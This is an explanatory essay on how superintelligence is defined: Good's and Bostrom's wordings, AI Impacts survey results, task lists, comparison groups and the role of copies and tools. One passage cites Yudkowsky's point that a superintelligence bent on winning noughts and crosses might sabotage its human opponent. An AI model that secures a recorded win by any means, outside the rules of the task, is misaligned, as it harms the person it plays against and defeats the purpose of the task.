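# Superintelligence: what it means for a machine to outperform humans in every domain, and whether that takes a body

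## What superintelligence means and what a claim of it leaves to be settled

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. That wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* spread the term beyond the small circle of AI researchers and futurists who had used it. People mostly apply it to future computer systems. It appears in forecasts, warnings about human extinction, companies' stated aims and proposals for laws, often without a definition. The idea is about fifty years older than the book, and the standard for what counts as superintelligence has changed in that time.

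### From "any man" to "humans"

The British statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this description requires the machine to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best comic novelist at writing comic novels, both by a wide margin. One human who stays ahead at any intellectual activity would disqualify it. Good used the word "all" to argue that such a machine could design still better machines, which follows immediately only if machine design is among the things it does better than people.

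Three decades later Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The comparison with humans has hardly changed here, since whoever outdoes the best brains outdoes any man however clever. What has changed is the breadth. "Practically every" lets a system lag in a few fields and still qualify, and Bostrom put no number on "a few". (Machine design could even be one of them, in which case Good's inference no longer goes through on the definition alone.)

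The 2014 definition, which *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes word for word, is looser still. Under it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" means much the same as the earlier "practically every", but the comparison is now with "humans", which could mean typical adults, rather than with the best human brains. The definition also limits the domains to those "of interest" without specifying whose interest. One chapter later in the 2014 book, Bostrom does compare the system with the best current human minds, but only across "many" very general domains, and he admits that this is still quite vague.

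Bostrom called the 2014 definition tentative, so it would be unfair to read too much into any one word of it. A rough definition is good enough for a book about what would happen if superintelligence existed, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular machine qualifies.

Definitions of superintelligence can be hard to apply, as a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 shows. They invited 549 people, most of them AI researchers or conference participants, and 170 answered. One question asked about a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions", which is stricter than the 2014 book's definition about which humans the machine must surpass, but looser about the range of things it must do better. An earlier question set a lower bar, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and one expert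 replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they might have done better to explain "most", and to say whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. These differ because a few very common jobs employ a great many people. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would get from the lower bar to the higher one within thirty years, but that estimate is hard to interpret because respondents may have had different machines in mind.

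Paraphrasing a definition also changes how capable a machine must be to meet it. The reference entry *Superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, uses the phrases "any human" and "all relevant domains", which are closer to Good's definition than to the book's.

| Definition | Humans to beat | Breadth | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any man, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
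| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much" |
| Bostrom's book, 2014, chapter 2 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| Bostrom's book, 2014, chapter 3 | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains | "greatly" |
| Müller and Bostrom, survey question | every human | most professions | "greatly" |

### What Bostrom left open, and his three forms

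Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves open how the intellect is built and whether it is conscious. In the 1998 paper he allows a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and Bostrom's *FAQ* entry (1998) adds a human brain with extra circuitry. In the book he grants that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions, but his subject is what would bring a superintelligence about and what it would then do. Because the definition concerns performance, the objection that a machine feels nothing does not count against a claim that uses it. None of these wordings requires a body or rules one out.

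In 1998 he did rule out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he had accepted groups, at least in principle, as one of three forms that a superintelligence could take.

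A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a detailed software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep.

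A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius on Newton's level, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

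A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Its thinking would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of chimpanzees or elephants. More chimpanzees, or faster-thinking ones, would not write a legal code, and Bostrom supposes that some problems are beyond us in the same way.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The guide also questions whether the collective form is a separate kind of ability, since a group seems to be a means of getting faster or better results. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. In the short run, the speed form suits long chains of steps that have to happen in order,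 while the collective form suits jobs that split neatly into parts.

The MegaEarth arithmetic has drawn an objection that matters in practice because software is easy to copy. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out that Europe had less than a sixth of its present population in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. On this view, the limit is how well a community organises and absorbs its own work. Others in the discussion reply that earlier generations took the easy discoveries, and one of them concedes that nobody there has evidence that would separate the explanations. A claim of superintelligence can be judged without settling this dispute, because Bostrom defines the collective form by its performance. A developer who can run a million copies of a system still has to show what they get done.

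The collective form also changes the comparison from a single human to any current cognitive system, including research institutes and whole economies. Bostrom ties "current" to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that humanity today might come close to counting as a superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

### Chess programs, AGI and superintelligence

A chess program that plays far better than any human but can do nothing else is a domain-specific superhuman system. Bostrom uses the program Deep Fritz to illustrate that such a system is not a superintelligence. But he allows terms like "engineering superintelligence" for a system that vastly outperforms the best human minds in one domain, provided the speaker states the restriction each time.

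This distinction was not always obvious. In 1976 Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence very close. It seemed natural to assume that anything able to beat a grandmaster must have a good general mind, because the humans who can do it have one. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Very high performance in one field is therefore weak evidence of ability in others, even if that field seems more profound than chess.

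Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, although authors set the level differently. An AGI has broad abilities but could be no better than a competent office worker at any task. A superintelligence must also outperform humans across that range, so it would meet most definitions of AGI. Speed alone could make the difference between the two. By Bostrom's account, a machine with exactly the abilities of an ordinary person would be a speed superintelligence if it ran ten thousand times as fast.

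Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and says this vagueness was harmless while every version of AGI was far away. Current systems are so uneven that they have met some people's definitions and fall well short of others', and people now picture different things when they hear the term.

Toner still recommends "superintelligence", which she defines as AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways, to people who want to say that AI could go much further than it has. She concedes that this term is also vague, but defends it because everything it might mean is still far beyond the systems we have. That seems right for pointing in a general direction, but the defence weakens as machines improve, and it doesn't help to decide whether a given machine is superintelligent. She also quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who complains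 that people can read phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways. Bostrom's 2014 definition uses both "cognitive" and "virtually all".

### Five things to settle

The differences between these definitions come from five choices. Anyone who claims that a machine is superintelligent has made all five, knowingly or not.

1. Which tasks count? A task is one piece of work with a standard of success, and a domain is a family of related tasks. "All intellectual activities", "domains of interest" and "most professions" give three different lists.
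2. Which humans are the comparison group? It could be the median adult, the best individual in each field or a large team of experts. For the collective form it includes existing organisations.
3. How large must the margin be? Every definition in the table has an adverb in this place and none has a number. It also matters whether the lead is in speed, in quantity or in the quality of the result.
4. How do the results combine into one verdict? A strict judge asks for dominance, which means that the machine is at least as good on every task and better on some. A lenient one takes an average, and then great strength at algebra can make up for weakness at planning.
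5. Does physical work count? Good wrote of intellectual activities and Bostrom of cognitive performance, which suggests that it doesn't. The survey asked about professions, and plumbers and surgeons have professions.

Even if each choice had only two options, there would be 2⁵, or 32, ways to read the same claim.

An investor and a labour lawyer might both use the same test report to judge the claim "this system is smarter than humans". The report covers twenty kinds of desk work, sixteen paid and four unpaid, such as settling a family quarrel. The system beats the median adult at all sixteen paid kinds and two of the unpaid ones. It beats the best specialist at nine of the paid kinds, mostly by a little, and at none of the unpaid ones. It has no robot attached and cannot lift a box.

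The investor says the sentence is true because she counts only paid desk work, compares the system with the median adult, accepts any lead and looks at the average. The lawyer says it is false because he counts all twenty kinds and physical work as well, compares the system with the best specialists and requires a wide lead everywhere. They both accept every score, and a twenty-first test wouldn't settle their disagreement because they would accept that result too.

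They can get further by filling in the five choices. Both accept that the system beats the median adult at all sixteen kinds of paid desk work, and both reject the claim that it is far ahead of the best specialists at all twenty kinds, and at physical work. They still disagree about which claim deserves the word "smarter", and that depends on what each wants the word for. The investor wants to know whether firms will buy the system, while the lawyer is drafting a rule that will apply once machines can replace anyone at anything.

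## Deciding which tasks count, and why "every task" cannot be taken literally

The investor who accepted the claim counted only paid desk work, while the lawyer who rejected it counted everything. Published definitions differ in a similar way over which tasks count. Four task lists are common, and a machine can pass one while failing another.

### Four lists in use

Many authors count only cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most "cognitive" tasks. The quotation marks are in the original, presumably because the category has no clear boundary. It includes proving a theorem and writing a letter of condolence, but not carrying a sofa upstairs. Surgery is harder to classify. A surgeon's brain controls the surgeon's hands, so whether stitching an artery is cognitive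 depends on whether motor control counts as thinking.

For superintelligence, the same report uses a wider list, "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", which is close to Bostrom's "domains of interest". It includes unpaid activities such as settling a family quarrel or playing the cello for pleasure, but excludes tasks nobody cares about, such as sorting random strings of letters by a useless rule. Some restriction of this kind is useful because most computable tasks would interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues also consider the set of all such tasks, roughly every problem that a computer program could set and score. They suggest that anyone who finds this set too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". Nobody can list all the future tasks, though, so a judge who uses this definition has to choose a cutoff date.

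OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bookkeeping and plumbing count as such work, but raising your own children doesn't, because it earns no wage. How much each task counts also changes with prices. Suppose an economy pays $60 billion a year for desk work and $40 billion for manual work, and a machine outperforms people at all of the desk work. The machine meets the definition, because desk work makes up 60% of the value. But the machine is cheap, and competition soon cuts what the economy pays for desk work by three quarters, to $15 billion. Desk work is now $15 billion of a $55 billion total, or 27%, so the same machine no longer meets the definition. A definition like this has to name the year whose prices it uses, or count hours of work instead.

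AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about machines that could do every task human workers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, says that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This covers work such as wiring a house, but not being a good friend. Because the definition includes cost, a machine that drafts better contracts than any lawyer but costs more to run than the lawyer charges would not qualify. Cost is relevant to the effect on jobs, but it has little to do with intelligence.

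### Tasks with a ceiling

The surveys' wording is the only one of the four without "most" or "virtually". Taken literally, "better at every task" rules out every possible machine, because some tasks have a limit on how well anyone can do them. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so even the most capable machine imaginable would be no better than a careful ten-year-old. Some paid work has limits too. A packer who checks whether a box holds twelve eggs is right practically every time, which leaves a machine almost no room to be more accurate.

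Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, deals with this in Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry on a wiki about AI safety and mathematics. He grades a machine's performance in a domain on a scale of five levels:

- subhuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time
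- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: nothing could do better

By his definition, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or, failing that, optimal in every cognitive domain. The machine that draws at noughts and crosses therefore meets the standard in that game. A machine that guesses fair coin flips correctly half the time also meets it in coin guessing, since no one can do better.

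This repair works whenever people know what perfect performance is. When they don't, a machine can still qualify by being far ahead of humans. Nobody has worked out perfect chess, for example, but a program that beats every human by a wide margin qualifies. Cases are harder to judge when performance is just short of perfect. Suppose the best proofreaders catch 99% of the spelling mistakes in a text and a machine catches 99.8%. The machine is not optimal, and a lead of 0.8 percentage points doesn't sound significant. But the machine misses only a fifth as many mistakes as the best humans do, which sounds like a large improvement. A judge has to say in advance whether to count successes or errors, or else accept "close to optimal" as good enough.

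Yudkowsky also points out that a superintelligence with a strong wish to win a real game of noughts and crosses against a person might sabotage its opponent. Getting a win recorded by any means is a different task from playing well within the rules, and only the latter has a ceiling that a child can reach.

### Tasks that need a human, or that people value because a human does them

A machine cannot serve on a jury, however well it weighs evidence, because the law reserves the job for people. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. This excludes only the juror's legal status and keeps the rest of the work, such as following the testimony, noticing that a witness has changed his story and arguing about it in the jury room. A machine can do all of that in a mock trial, and someone can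 score it.

The exclusion works well for jurors because the law requires them to be human, and changing that law wouldn't make any machine more capable. It works less well where the requirement comes from custom or feeling. A dying patient, for example, may want a human being at the bedside. One assessor will say that being human is an advantage in itself and exclude the task, while another will say that the machine is worse at comforting people. The survey's instruction doesn't settle which of them is right, and a developer who wants to claim superintelligence could exclude many tasks this way. A definition meant for others to apply would be better if it listed the excluded tasks by name.

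Sport raises the same problem more sharply. A motorcycle covers five kilometres faster than any runner, but people don't count that as a sporting achievement, because they watch a race to see what human legs can do. People value some art for similar reasons. The 2023 survey had milestones in both areas, each of which replaces what people value with a measurable result. They include a two-legged robot that beats human runners in a 5 km city race, a Top 40 pop song, and new songs that listeners could not tell from the real work of an artist such as Taylor Swift.

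For songs, a blind comparison can test whether the swap is fair. If listeners prefer the human's song only when they know who made it, they value its human origin, and the exclusion applies. If they still prefer it when they don't know, the machine wrote a worse song. There is no such test for a race, because spectators can see who is running. Excluding the human aspect leaves only the speed, which isn't why people watch. The exclusion therefore saves the claim by narrowing it, since a machine could be better at every remaining task while people still paid to watch each other run.

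### Tasks built against the solver

Someone can also design a task so that one particular solver must fail at it. Suppose a machine announces every morning whether Ben will drink tea or coffee, and Ben reads the announcement and drinks the other one. The machine is wrong every day, however clever it is. Ben's sister knows his habit, so she can read the announcement and predict his drink correctly every day, which means an ordinary person beats any machine at this task.

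The best-known argument of this type comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence, now called its Gödel sentence, that in effect states that the system cannot prove it, and that the system indeed cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A machine that asserts only what some formal system can prove will never assert that system's Gödel sentence, but a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, because the system cannot prove it. Lucas concluded that there is always something a mathematician can do that the machine can't. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

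One reply is that humans have blind spots of the same kind. Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but everybody else can assert it without trouble, and nobody thinks this makes Lucas less intelligent than they are. Similarly, Ben could read his sister's forecasts and defy those too. The mathematician's advantage also depends on knowing that the formal system is consistent, which may be impossible for anyone to know if the system is complicated enough. And a second machine that works from a stronger system can prove the first machine's Gödel sentence.

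The reply shows that such tasks give humans no general advantage over machines, but the literal claim is still false because Ben's sister beats the machine at predicting Ben. To fix that, the list must include only tasks that set the same problem for everyone who attempts them. "Predict a man who will do the opposite of what you announce" meets this requirement. Everyone who tries it scores zero, which is the best possible score, so Yudkowsky's "optimal" clause covers it.

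Even with fair wording, nothing comes first everywhere. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI, a mathematical agent too demanding for any computer to run, as the upper limit of machine intelligence, and they note that even AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every single environment. (The No Free Lunch theorem is a related result about averages over all possible problems.)

### What no agent can do

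Besides ceilings, blind spots and legal rules, humans and machines both face other limits that matter a good deal in practice. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds in a table.

Some limits on what a machine can do come from fundamental physics. Nothing carries information faster than light, so a machine on Earth cannot react to an accident on Mars until at least three minutes after it happens. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and there are upper limits on how fast computation can run and how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy.

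Experiments take time, and simulations often aren't precise enough to replace them when the subject is a living organism, an economy or the weather. Bostrom's software brain runs ten thousand times as fast as a human one, so a week spent waiting for a cell culture to grow would feel to it like about 190 years. It couldn't make the cells divide any faster, though it could plan many more experiments while it waited.

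Building things also takes time, energy and material, and some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in a finite space or with finite energy. Measurements have finite precision and nobody starts with complete knowledge, which limits how well any agent can predict or control a system.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs, adds another kind of limit. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and with 30 cities he has more than 10³⁰, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless on any computer. However, such limits often concern the worst case, and approximate methods usually find very good routes quickly. The last kind of limit is logical. Examples are Gödel's result and the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

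All of these limits also apply to humans, who in most cases are nowhere near them. A machine could therefore outperform humans by a wide margin and still not be able to do everything. For example, it could be better than every living chemist and still have to wait for cells to grow.

The limits aren't very reassuring either. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to use their table to predict any concrete feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. None of the six limits obviously rules these out or shows that a superintelligence could achieve them. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry compares a superintelligence to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a firefighter's suit to withstand.

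He also proposes a standard for questions that no agent can answer exactly. A superintelligence would not get the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly right, but no human should be able to tell whether its estimate is too high or too low, because the machine would already have taken into account any reason a human could give for expecting an error. This standard is much easier to check than perfection. If a group of experts can reliably improve a machine's forecasts by correcting them, the machine is not superintelligent at forecasting, even if its average score is impressive.

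### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The AI Impacts surveys contain the best evidence that people do not take "every task" literally. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues answered questions about future progress, and random subsets often received different versions of a question. One version used the definition of high-level machine intelligence above, with "every task". The other was about the full automation of labour, meaning that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions contained the exclusion about jurors and an instruction to consider what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt.

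Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks (1,714 respondents) and in 2116, 69 years later, for all occupations (774 respondents).

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, asked whether the respondents really expect machines to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then go unused for several generations. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption doesn't explain the answers.

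Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they mention two differences in the questions besides the wording. Only respondents who got the version about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the version about occupations first had to estimate when four particular occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then think of one that would be among the last to go. That could push their dates back, because they would already have a hard case in mind when asked about all occupations, while someone who reads "every task" probably pictures typical tasks. But everyone who answered about occupations got these preliminary questions, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap they caused.

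Another change of wording had a smaller effect. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while others estimated the chance by a fixed year. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second.

The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about it, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date is now 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

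| When respondents answered | Number | All tasks, 50% | All occupations, 50% | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is the smallest so far, but it is still longer than most careers, and the researchers who ran the survey still cannot explain it. These are the current figures, but the answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect anything AI systems have done since. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from.

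One way to handle the gap is to pool the answers to both questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data this way and recommends a range instead of a single year. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines could do all tasks or occupations. This range represents expert opinion more faithfully than 2047 alone. But part of the spread comes from the difference between the questions rather than from uncertainty about AI, and the range doesn't show how large that part is.

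### How a bad list shows itself

A task list can be bad even if every task on it is reasonable. The most common fault is choosing tasks because they are easy to score. Such lists are full of exam questions and coding problems with automatic checks, but never include running a school for five years. Results from the 2023 survey hint at how much this matters. Besides the two broad questions, the survey included questions about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions and winning the Putnam mathematics competition. Respondents gave all but six of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, yet they put the full automation of labour 93 years away. Some of that difference is probably due to wording again, but respondents also seem to expect machines to master tasks sooner when people can describe them in a line and score them.

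A task list may also leave out in advance what the machine cannot do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well language models do the work of various occupations, started with 18,786 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each job involves. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 11,768, or 62.6%. They also capped the models' answers at 700 words, partly to reduce the work for the experts who graded them. Both choices make sense in a study of what language models are useful for, but they would mislead anyone who took the scores as a share of all work. A system that succeeded at 80% of the filtered tasks would have shown success at only about 50% of the original list.

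The same label can refer to different lists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap from Grace's 2023 survey but mistakenly defines the earlier milestone in the words of Müller and Bostrom's older survey, probably because both surveys used the abbreviation HLMI. With the older definition, the gap no longer looks odd, since one would expect machines to reach typical human performance in most professions long before they outperform humans in all of them.

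A judge can check for the first two faults by drawing fifty tasks at random from a source compiled without the machine in mind and counting how many the developer's list covers. The full O*NET database would suit paid work. For the rest of life, the judge could use national statistics offices' time-use surveys, in which people write down what they did all day.

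## Deciding which humans to compare with, and how far ahead the machine must be

People who agree on which tasks to test can still disagree about which humans the machine must outperform, and by how much. The options range from an ordinary adult to the whole of humanity.

### From the median adult to the best person alive

People vary too much for "human level" to be a standard by itself. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on AI policy, makes this point about people's ability at any given kind of cognitive work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds differences in schooling and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level intelligence" cannot be the basis of a theoretical definition. A judge can still compare a machine with humans without such a definition by naming a group and its working conditions, such as certified translators with dictionaries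 and a day per document.

The lowest standard in common use is the ability of an ordinary adult. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median human, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". To measure machines against a similar standard, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) giving the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The machine's result is the percentage of those adults that it outperforms.

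Comparing a machine with a sample of adults works for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering a list or following a conversation, but badly for skills that most people never learn. Probably fewer than one British adult in a hundred can read Japanese, so a machine that recognises a few hundred characters would beat 99% of a British sample at translating from it, even though it would translate too poorly for professional work.

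In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by comparing the machine with adults who have the skill in question. They grade performance in levels, starting at 0 for software without AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Standard | Single-purpose examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems |
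| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4, Virtuoso, later Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

In this scheme, a system that reaches level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks is an artificial superintelligence. A later version renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the same percentiles. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, still gives the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The paper by Burnell and colleagues, which shares three authors with the "Levels" paper, uses a different comparison group but doesn't revise the levels.

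A "skilled adult" can be less skilled than the term suggests. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues count everyone who is literate and fluent, so the median skilled adult is an ordinary person who writes emails, a much weaker writer than the median professional. In chess, the 99th percentile is a good club player if the group is everyone who knows the rules, and roughly a master if it is everyone with a tournament rating.

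Level 5 replaces the percentiles with a requirement that the machine beat everyone, by any margin. A general system slightly better than the best human at each task would be a superintelligence on this scale, but not by Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be greatly better. It seems the machine must also win reliably. Deep Blue is only at level 4 although it beat the world chess champion, presumably because it lost a game in the match, as AlphaGo did against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

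The best person differs from task to task. Keep the Future Human notes that no human performs at top expert level in everything, and that only a large collection of experts can cover that range together. Finding the best person is also hard in fields that lack the rankings kept in chess and athletics; nobody knows, for example, who the best living head teacher is.

Testing a sample of people doesn't solve this, because the top score depends heavily on the size of the sample. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 people will typically score about 75 and the best of 10,000 about 88. A machine that scores 80 would beat everyone in the small sample but lose to about thirteen people in the large one. Burnell and colleagues therefore prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum, whose uncertainty is hard to quantify. They add that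 even a highly representative sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability, so a machine at the 99th percentile in everything would need further scrutiny.

### Organisations, humanity and the year 2010

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with organisations, partly because a large company can do things no individual can, such as design an airliner, and partly because they then don't have to separate individuals from collectives. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural products, such as textbooks, available in 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also finish in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Against a group of 20,000, it would have to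 do better in one year than people do in 200,000 person-years of work.

The human group may use whatever arrangement suits the task, including sending its best member to work alone. This matters because adding people doesn't always make a group stronger. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game of chess over the internet against Garry Kasparov by voting on each move, and he won. A comparison with "all of humanity" is unclear because eight billion people have never worked on one task together. Keep the Future Human defines superintelligence as outperforming "collective human expertise", but a judge still has to decide how the experts are organised. Genewein and colleagues assume good coordination and let their group recruit from the entire human population. Beating that group is probably the closest thing to beating humanity at a single task that anyone could define.

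The date is there because the standard would otherwise rise as humans got better tools. If the people in the comparison could use any technology, they could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the task. No machine could then count as superintelligent, since the humans could always match it. According to the report, ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to do this. The report gives no reason for choosing 2010, but the year falls just before the breakthroughs that led to current AI systems.

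Fixing the date keeps the standard stable, but the standard becomes less informative over time. A machine in 2035 might outperform any organisation using 2010 technology and still lose to a 2035 company whose staff use other AI systems. Someone who wants to know whether people could compete with the machine, or keep control of it, needs to compare it with the 2035 company.

Nobody can run the comparison with 2010, either. The best substitute is the historical record of what fields and companies of that size achieved in a decade. No machine can meet the speed requirement on tasks that are mostly waiting, such as a medical trial that has to follow its patients for ten years, so a judge should name these as exceptions.

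Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence". A weak system would fail because the people in the group could raise the score by doing the work themselves, so the definition doesn't need a separate requirement that the system beat people. Yudkowsky's standard for estimates is that no human can find a way to improve the machine's answer, and this definition extends that standard to every task.

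They reject it for two reasons. First, its bar is higher than theirs, possibly much higher, because people with AI tools might still improve the results of a system already far beyond any human organisation. Second, the name could mislead. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results they find useful and worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete.

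The second reason is more an objection to the label than to the test. The test can be run this year, whereas nobody can assemble 20,000 experts with the equipment of 2010. A judge can give the same hundred problems to the system alone and to the system with a team of specialists, then compare the results. If the specialists improve the results, that also shows where the machine is weak.

### What counts as the machine

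The comparison has two sides, and "the machine" is as vague as "humans". Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, that is, running copies of a program. They list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or faster computing:

- Input and output: current language models can take in several books in seconds.
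- Processing speed: extra computing power lets a system take its steps faster or take more of them at once.
- Memory: a system can hold far more in mind than a person can, and memorise large parts of the internet.
- Independence from hardware: a system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Exact copying: a copy includes everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause it, store it and start it again.
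- Sharing experience: what one copy learns can pass to the others directly, without anyone having to teach it.

Suppose a translation program is exactly as good as an average human translator but takes only ten days over a book. With 100,000 copies, its owner can translate a library of a million books in 100 days. An agency with 1,000 translators, each of whom finishes four books a year, would need 250 years. The copies translate far more than any human organisation does, but no better than an average translator, and the best translator of poetry still does a better job on a sonnet than all 100,000 of them. They could write 100,000 drafts, but something would have to recognise the best one. Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting more of them helps less than consulting more people.

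The number of copies a developer can afford changes quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. At that rate, in ten years developers could run ten billion copies for each one they can run today. They stress that the estimate is uncertain and that the trend may not last. But if even part of this growth happens, the same unchanged model could go from outperforming individuals to outperforming large organisations at some tasks. A claim of superintelligence should therefore state how many copies were running, for how long and at what cost.

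A comparison with humans should also state which tools and other software the model used. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and any other AI systems it can call on, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They admit that the same model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is acceptable when judging what a product can do, but judging the model itself requires results with and without the extra software.

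The engineer K. Eric Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that superintelligence need not be a single system. He described a comprehensive set of AI services, each doing a bounded job, such as designing a circuit or checking a contract. Some would develop new services as people needed them. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, though no part of the set would be generally intelligent or pursue its own goals across all these fields.

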